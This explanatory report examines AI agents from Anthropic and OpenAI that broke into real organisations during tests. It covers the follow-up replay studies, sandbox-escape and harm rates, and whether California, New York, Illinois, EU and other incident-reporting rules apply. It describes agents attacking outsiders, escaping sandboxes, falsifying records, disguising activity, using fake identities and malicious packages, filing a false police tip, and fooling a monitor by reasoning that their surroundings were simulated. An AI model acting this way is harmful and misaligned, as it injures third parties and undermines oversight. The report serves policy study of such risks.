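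The second stage has another weakness because the reviewer reads the reasoning of the model it is checking. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

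The wider search found all four known incidents again, including that one. This is some evidence of a good capture rate, the share of qualifying events that a system records, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic had also found these four before, so they may have been easier to spot than any that remain.

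Anthropic reported that the search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones. The false police tip dates from July, but Anthropic found it almost three weeks after publishing that result. Either the transcript was not among the 481 million searched, the search missed it, or it was less severe than the cases Anthropic was reporting.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

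In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. It argued that models told they were offline could reasonably take real systems for part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

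By 31 August Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the set-up. On 9 September it named two faults: biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Some press coverage kept the older explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the model had believed the information in its environment, the claim Anthropic had just withdrawn.

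Much of the support for the change came from replaying the incidents with altered evidence. Anthropic ran each replay many times and used another model to grade the results. Each of the three models from the July report had a different problem.

Whether its surroundings were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. In replays from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger signs that it was on the real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

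Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but information about permission did. In unedited replays, it acted against the company's site 69 per cent of the time. A banner on the site prohibiting access cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which was reading pages or data, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was probably luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when Anthropic gave it a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. Better instructions might have prevented this incident, and perhaps also the one involving Opus 4.6, which kept asking to stop.

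#### Newer models in simulated tests

Replays start from a situation that a model has already reached. To see how often models would reach such situations, Anthropic also built new scenarios and ran them from the beginning, with an automated auditor simulating everything the model interacted with. One was a hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, models were given ordinary coding tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

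| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking test | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82 per cent for Mythos 5 comes from 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better but still caused severe harm in about a third of runs. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, so it would have had a perfect score on a test for escapes alone. The two scenarios involve different work, so the columns are not directly comparable, but a low rate of escape attempts does not guarantee good conduct towards outsiders.

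Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly decided that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, which is a problem that no simulated test can avoid.

AISI ran its own simulations of the GitHub incident and gave this excuse less weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

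Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models notice they are being tested. If the models are noticing the test, the lower rates in the table are a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did. This counts against the second explanation, but models do not write down everything they notice.

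#### What was known in July

Anthropic's explanation changed from "operational failure" to "biased reasoning and recklessness" in just under six weeks, and the two explanations call for different fixes. A faulty connection calls for a network check, but the later explanation led Anthropic to examine how it had trained Mythos 5. It found that it had left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task. Staff had preferred using the version trained without them. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

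Anthropic established the basic facts in a day. By 24 July it knew that its models had entered real organisations' systems through a connection that should not have existed, and nothing it learned later changed that. A rule requiring it to report what the agent had reached would have produced an accurate report within days.

### How severe were the break-ins?

Anthropic calls the four incidents serious but gives reasons for seeing them as limited. The models pursued only the exercise they were given. Each worked alone, none tried to hide what it had done, and some tried to stop. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it tested. It considers the faults worse examples of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

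These points matter for judging how dangerous the models are, but some of them hold only for these four cases. In AISI's test, which Anthropic's September assessment did not cover, an agent running on Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity when challenged. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

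These distinctions also matter much less to the affected organisations. A company whose login details have leaked has to replace them whether the agent broke out of a sandbox or used an open connection, and whether or not the agent thought the company was real. The company also has to find out about the leak. The organisation that the early version of Opus 4.6 entered in January heard about it from Anthropic at least six months later, because Anthropic did not find the incident until August.

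## Reporting laws for AI developers

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July 2026, California was the only American state with a law in force that required AI developers to report safety incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act had required such reports from developers of the most capable models since August 2025. All these laws define incidents mainly by harm, and it is doubtful that any of them required either company to report the break-ins.

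### California's four categories

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds of event that qualify:

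- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

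A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers autonomous hacking only when it risks harm on that scale.

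Deception is the only category that can apply to an event that did no harm, and the only one with an exclusion for evaluations. Developers regularly run tests that try to provoke a model into deceiving them, and without the exclusion a successful test could become a reportable incident.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

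The public has no right to see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary. The reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. Even if SB 53 had covered the January break-in by Anthropic's model, the affected organisation might have learned nothing as a result.

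Normally every three months, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary might include something like OpenAI's message board, but only if the developer considered it relevant to that risk.

### How the definition became narrower

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a July hearing, gives that draft's definition.

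| Category | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

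The drafters lowered the number of casualties required by the definition, but every other change to it made it narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its September analysis that the drafters were responding to opponents. One amendment it lists limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others excluded models below the computing threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

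Some of the changes to the July draft were defensible. The draft set no minimum for financial loss or property damage, and neither version defined "loss of control". A developer might reasonably have wondered whether it had to file a report every time a coding agent deleted a customer's file. Cal OES could have received thousands of reports of agent bugs.

The change to the weights category is harder to defend because, as Gomez and colleagues warn, a developer may never see the harm that follows a theft. The July draft would have required developers to report the theft itself, but the enacted law requires a report only after somebody is hurt, when the state has already lost its best chance to prepare.

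The amendments also affected whether the July 2026 intrusion would have to be reported. Under the July draft, there were two plausible grounds for a mandatory report. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials, which could well have counted as damage to money or property. OpenAI's agents had also falsified records, and the draft would not have required anyone to show that this raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the enacted law, only one ground remained for reporting the intrusion, and it was doubtful.

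### California's decision on the Hugging Face intrusion

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light because the companies chose to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything yet. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not mention any report.

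The statute's 50-person and billion-dollar figures are part of its definition of catastrophic risk, not its test for loss of control, so a loss of control that injured one person would be reportable. Bauer-Kahan spoke as if the figures were part of that test when she said the law left "gaping holes" because a very serious cyberattack might do less than a billion dollars of damage. Her criticism still applies to the intrusion, because it injured nobody.

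OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not say whether the company had lost control of its models. He told the committees that the term has technical and legal meanings, and that the answer depends on factors such as whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. In July, the agents were still trying to pass their test, but nobody at OpenAI contained them for more than a week, so these two factors support different answers.

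A month later, Cal OES told the news site Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible for routine incidents such as phishing and stolen passwords, since an office that deals with catastrophic risk has little use for most of those reports. But it is a weak answer in this case, in which a developer's own agents broke into another company with nobody directing them. Snow himself had told the hearing that such events differed from the threats his office usually described, because there was no attacker.

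State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, objected to the general approach of waiting for an attack before deciding how to respond. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed so the state could update it as threats evolved.

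Others have since called for a wider law. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the Governor of California (2026) recommended expanding incident reporting.

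### Whether the deception category applied

Snow did not say which part of the definition the intrusion did not meet. Three of the categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it soon after OpenAI's first announcement, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the intrusion arguably did not have to be reported, but that each element of the test was uncertain.

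Their first doubt was whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all, or had simply used every means available to solve the task. The evidence of deception is stronger now. No outside investigator had published findings from the transcripts when they wrote, or by the August hearing. On 26 August the investigators reported that agents had deliberately falsified records, and OpenAI described how agents had used a forged token on its server. OpenAI could still argue that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that didn't exist in its version of the test. But the statute covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" a developer's monitoring, so coverage seems to depend on the purpose of the techniques, not on whether they worked.

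The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If every event during any evaluation were exempt, the law would not cover the setting in which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

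The hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion far from the mass injury or damage the statute describes. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, so such a rise can't be enough on its own to meet the requirement.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. They also cooperated in large numbers. An official who learned this could fairly conclude that the risk of a much larger attack was higher than it had seemed in June. But the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The natural baseline is the developer's own earlier assessment, so the developer is in the best position to argue that the risk has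 not increased.

The evidence available by the end of August made a reasonable but far from certain case that the law required a report. A company's lawyers could in good faith advise against reporting. Arnold and Llerena see this as a flaw in the law's design, because a developer has to settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it knows whether to report, and the state needs the report to investigate those questions. A definition based on whether an agent crossed a boundary would avoid most of this difficulty. OpenAI knew on 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and it didn't need to determine their motives to know this.

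OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a day after it made the connection and two weeks before SB 53's 15-day limit would have expired. This voluntary disclosure was also far more detailed than anything the law could have required. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and a company with more to hide could have said nothing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. As in California, lawmakers started with a wider definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, which covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the ...".

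That phrase would have described the Hugging Face intrusion well, but also much harmless behaviour, including the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May. The requirement that the event suggest critical harm would have had to exclude the trivial cases. The final version dropped the phrase. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York, Illinois and California now define a critical safety incident identically.

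The laws set different reporting deadlines and count them from different events. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's reports go to a new office in the state's financial services department.

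When the reporting deadline starts running may matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an agent disrupts a hospital's booking system and a patient dies the same night. In California, the developer could spend weeks establishing whether the disruption caused the death, and argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours would begin once the facts made it reasonable to believe the disruption caused the death, so it would be harder for a company to delay a report by leaving its internal investigation unfinished.

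According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's wording on catastrophic risk, including the reference to a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

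Law firms give different start dates for the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin a year later. Either way, neither state's law applied to the events of 2026. If the same events happened after both laws were in force, a developer would have less time to decide but the same uncertainty about deception and catastrophic risk.

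### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
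- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 applies this definition to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities.

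The European definition is broader than California's in most respects. It can cover serious harm to one person's property or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. But it has no equivalent of California's deception category. If an agent disabled its developer's monitoring and an engineer caught it before anything else happened, SB 53 might require a report, but Article 3(49) would not, because none of the four results it lists had occurred.

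#### The Code of Practice

The Act sets no deadline in days for these developers. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025. Companies may sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. A signatory must send its first report within the following times after it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved:

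- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. A full account under the Code contains much more than California's short statement. It covers the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response, an analysis of the root cause, and any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. The AI Office would therefore learn about near misses only when they were connected to a serious incident. The Commission has issued a template for the reports.

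The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention, and gives the theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks as examples. Under the Code, a developer should report the theft of its model's weights within five days, even if nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. California's legislature removed this type of event from its bill.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report

The Hugging Face intrusion appears to fit the Code's description closely. Agents took control of OpenAI's package server and then attacked Hugging Face, so both companies had a cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

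But a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's requirements. If a cybersecurity breach leads to none of the four results in Article 3(49), OpenAI could argue that the Act did not require a report. Hugging Face is an important service for AI developers, but it would be a stretch to call it critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. The agents copied code and data without destroying them, so it is debatable whether they did "serious harm to property". A breach of fundamental-rights obligations would probably depend on whether the agents obtained personal data about people in Europe.

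People also disagree about whether the Act applied to the test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and they were taking an internal test, so the exclusion fits on a literal reading.

Three points count against that reading. First, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI could answer that it never planned such a test, since its agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, but it would be odd if a developer kept a research exemption because its containment had failed. Second, the exclusion protects only work that comes before a release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a small part in the intrusion.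 Third, a recital to the Act suggests that lawmakers did not expect internal work to remain exempt once it affected outsiders. The recital, which helps to interpret the Act but creates no obligations itself, describes when a developer's purely internal use of its own model falls outside the rules, and one condition is that the use does not affect people's rights.

GPT-5.6 Sol's role is probably the most useful of these for a regulator, because it doesn't require a broad interpretation of the exclusion. But the regulator would have to connect the harm to the released model's role in an attack that another model led.

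OpenAI notified the AI Office without waiting for answers to these questions. That was prudent, but it also meant the company did not have to defend a decision not to report. The Commission's planned investigations could produce the first official view of how far the research exclusion extends.

The timing complicates any enforcement. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not use its powers to demand information, evaluate models and fine these developers until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the scope of the exclusion has large financial stakes for a company of OpenAI's size.

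### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published non-binding definitions that give governments a shared vocabulary. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

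The OECD's list of harms is close to the one in the EU's Act, but the OECD does not require an incident to be serious and has a separate term, "serious AI incident", for the worse cases. Its definition mentions development as well as use, so it gives developers no reason to treat internal testing as a special case.

The OECD differs most from the reporting laws in its hazard category, which covers events that did no harm, including near misses. The category also covers circumstances, so the connection that Irregular and Anthropic left open by mistake was a hazard from the day a model could have used it. Wei and Heim would call that connection an "issue" and separate it from near misses. This distinction matters to regulators because a reporting deadline can run from the date of a near miss, whereas an open connection may have existed for months before anyone noticed it.

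"Plausibly" is a low bar, since almost any agent with internet access could plausibly do some harm. This causes few problems in a public database, which can hold thousands of entries and let researchers sort them, but a law that set a 72-hour reporting deadline for every hazard would be unworkable.

### Applying the laws to both companies

California law is even less likely to require a report of Anthropic's four break-ins than of the Hugging Face intrusion. The break-ins injured nobody, and Anthropic says none of the models tried to hide what it had done, which would rule out the deception category. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, said one of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages reports about such models. She asked whether the law's computing threshold for frontier models was still set at the right level.

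SB 53's deception category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so an agent can lie to outsiders without triggering a report under it. In the AISI test, for example, the agent that invented people to promote its malicious code was deceiving a volunteer on GitHub rather than the developer.

Claude models' use of URL shorteners to get past limits in Anthropic's web-fetching tool comes closer to the law's wording, because it subverted a developer's control, arguably by disguising an address. But it would fail the law's test for catastrophic risk, and reviewing it would not be worth Cal OES's time.

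The European definition gives more weight to what happened to the victims. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a person's private information, and Opus 4.7 downloaded users' records from a real company. If those people were in Europe, the models' actions arguably led to a breach of data-protection rules, which exist to protect a fundamental right. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published exposed a security company's login details, which more plausibly counts as serious harm to property. The research exclusion would most plausibly cover the early version of Opus 4.6 and the unreleased research model. For the other two models, it would depend on whether Anthropic ran the tests before or after release.

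The table lists the most plausible category for each group of events. The entries for New York and Illinois assume that the same events happened once those laws were in force.

| Law or definition | OpenAI: message board and internet access, May | OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion, July | Anthropic: four break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Deception, if it showed increased catastrophic risk | None |
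| New York and Illinois | None | Same as California | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | None | Property, or fundamental rights if personal data was involved | Fundamental rights, or property for the malicious package |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably none | Serious cybersecurity breach | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| OECD | Hazard | Incident | Incident |

The Code of Practice is the only reporting rule that covers both companies' break-ins without a strained argument, because its reporting requirement depends on the type of event rather than the amount of harm. The Code applies whether the agent escaped from its sandbox or used a connection that someone had left open.

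None of the reporting rules clearly covers the events of May, although a report then could have reached a regulator six weeks before the intrusion. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications would also go unreported. The tip was at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, since a detective who believed it could have investigated an innocent person, but no one is required to report a hazard.

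## Computer security: events, incidents, breaches and vulnerabilities

Security teams had to decide which events to report long before AI agents existed. They sort what happens on their systems into events, incidents and breaches, each narrower than the last. Separate published criteria cover whether a flaw in a product is a vulnerability that its maker ought to fix.

### Events and incidents

The standard American definitions come from NIST, the federal agency for technical standards. Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as "any observable occurrence that involves computing assets", such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. Someone often has to analyse an adverse event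 before deciding whether it is an incident.

For "incident", the guide borrows the wording of a 2014 federal law, now in the U.S. Code (2020). An occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions:

- it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a computer system or the information in it
- it "constitutes a violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law, or of an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use

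Neither condition requires any damage, so an agent's failed attempt can be an incident. Under the first condition, whether it counts depends on the word "imminently". On 8 May, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch files for it. The danger was remote if the server would have refused every similar request, but much closer if another route was open and the agent was still looking. Other agents had found a way through the server to the internet by 26 May, but nobody examining only the failed request could have known how many routes remained.

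The second condition is easier to apply. If a company forbids probing its internal servers, an agent that probes one has broken the rule even if the probe fails. But this condition depends on there being a rule, and the prompts in Anthropic's and AISI's tests did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. A failed attack in either test might not have broken any written policy, and an assessor would then have had to rely on the word "imminently".

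The phrase "imminent threat of violation" may be more useful for agents than for people, because agents often write down what they are about to do, and few employees do. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and then wrote that it should continue. A monitor that read this in time could have classed it as an incident before the agent ran its next command.

The words "without lawful authority" in the federal definition mean that ordinary hacking tests don't count as incidents. OpenAI can authorise an agent to attack one of its own practice machines, and that attack is then only an event. In ExploitGym, the authority covered only the assigned target. By 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were using the package server as a way into the rest of the network. That activity already met the federal definition of an incident. One of the guide's examples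 of an incident is an attacker obtaining administrator credentials at a software provider, which puts its customers' data at risk even if the attacker never uses the credentials.

Calling the event an incident would not have determined how to respond to it. According to Nelson and colleagues, NIST's previous guide, from 2012, treated incidents as rare, narrow problems that a separate team could usually resolve in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. OpenAI's response in early July fit the older pattern, lasting about two days.

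Some organisations define incidents more broadly. GSA's *Security incidents*, a handbook page for a technology team in the US government, uses "potentially" instead of "imminently", and staff are advised to report early and often. The failed request of 8 May would clearly qualify under this wording, but so would almost any mistake by an agent that holds a password, so the definition is better suited to internal escalation than to outside reports.

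### How many incidents are breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so potential exposure does not count. The report combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The table's figures for finance and healthcare also appear in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

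| Group | Incidents | Breaches | Share that were breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31,861 | 22,625 | 71% |
| Denial of service | 5,514 | 3 | Under 0.1% |
| Misuse of access by insiders | 1,141 | 766 | 67% |
| Employees' errors | 1,757 | 1,750 | Over 99% |
| Finance and insurance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 34% |
| Healthcare | 1,492 | 1,438 | 96% |

The overall share depends heavily on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it slows or fails. They can take a bank's website offline without disclosing any data. Of the other incidents, 86 per cent were breaches. Finance is among the industries these attacks hit most often, which helps explain its low share. Verizon also warns that reporting requirements differ between industries, so the gap between finance and healthcare doesn't show that hospitals are worse at protecting data.

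The 71 per cent figure also doesn't measure the chance that an attack becomes a breach, because the data include only incidents with a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This excludes failed attacks, although the federal definition would count some of them as incidents. Somebody also has to notice an incident and share it with a contributor. In an appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the report's percentages as probabilities for their own organisations.

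The breach definition covers some serious AI events but not others. Claude Opus 4.6 read a person's private information in January, and Opus 4.7 downloaded users' records, so both caused breaches. Opus 4.7 also deleted a user's account, which was an incident but not a breach, because it involved a loss of integrity or availability rather than a disclosure. The crash of OpenAI's package server on 4 July was also an incident but not in itself a breach.

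The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public form in the ordinary way, so it gained no unauthorised access and took no data. The false statement arguably damaged the integrity of police information, but security teams normally use "integrity" when discussing tampering with data, not false statements submitted through the intended form. An organisation that relied on these definitions alone could conclude that no security incident had occurred.

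### Thresholds for telling outsiders

The federal definition of an incident is too broad to use as a reporting threshold for private companies, so the United States and the European Union have written narrower definitions for essential services. The two differ on whether potential harm is enough to require a report.

#### CIRCIA

The American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), does not yet require reports because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first complete a rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies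 have to report incidents to CISA.

Under the proposed rule, a company must report a "substantial cyber incident". Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) summarises the four kinds of impact that would qualify, any one of which is enough:

- substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant disruption of operations
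- significant compromise through a third party, such as a cloud provider

The criteria set no numerical thresholds, so a company has to decide for itself what is "substantial" or "significant". It would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident had occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

NIST's definition covers failed attempts mainly because it includes occurrences that imminently jeopardise a system or its information. CIRCIA excludes these unless the jeopardy is actual, and it also has no equivalent of the policy-violation condition. If an agent tried and failed to enter a power company's network, that would be an incident under NIST's definition, but the company would not have to report it under CIRCIA.

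Even so, many companies think the proposal is too broad. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes their fear that the definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact events. CISA scheduled public meetings on the proposal for 9 March to 2 April 2026.

#### NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers organisations it classes as essential or important in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people or companies. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report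 within a month of that notification.

The words "capable of" mean that potential harm counts once an incident has occurred. The directive uses a separate term, "near miss", for an event that could have compromised data or services but did not. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily.

For some digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces, the European Commission added more precise criteria in a 2024 regulation. Any one of these makes an incident significant:

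- a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of trade secrets
- a death, or considerable damage to someone's health
- successful and unauthorised access that appears malicious and could cause severe operational disruption

Other thresholds depend on the type of service. A cloud provider, for example, must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Smaller incidents also count together if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and jointly exceed the financial limit. This rule is close to what Gomez and colleagues want for AI incidents, but it adds up only financial losses and not, for instance, repeated attempts to get out of a sandbox.

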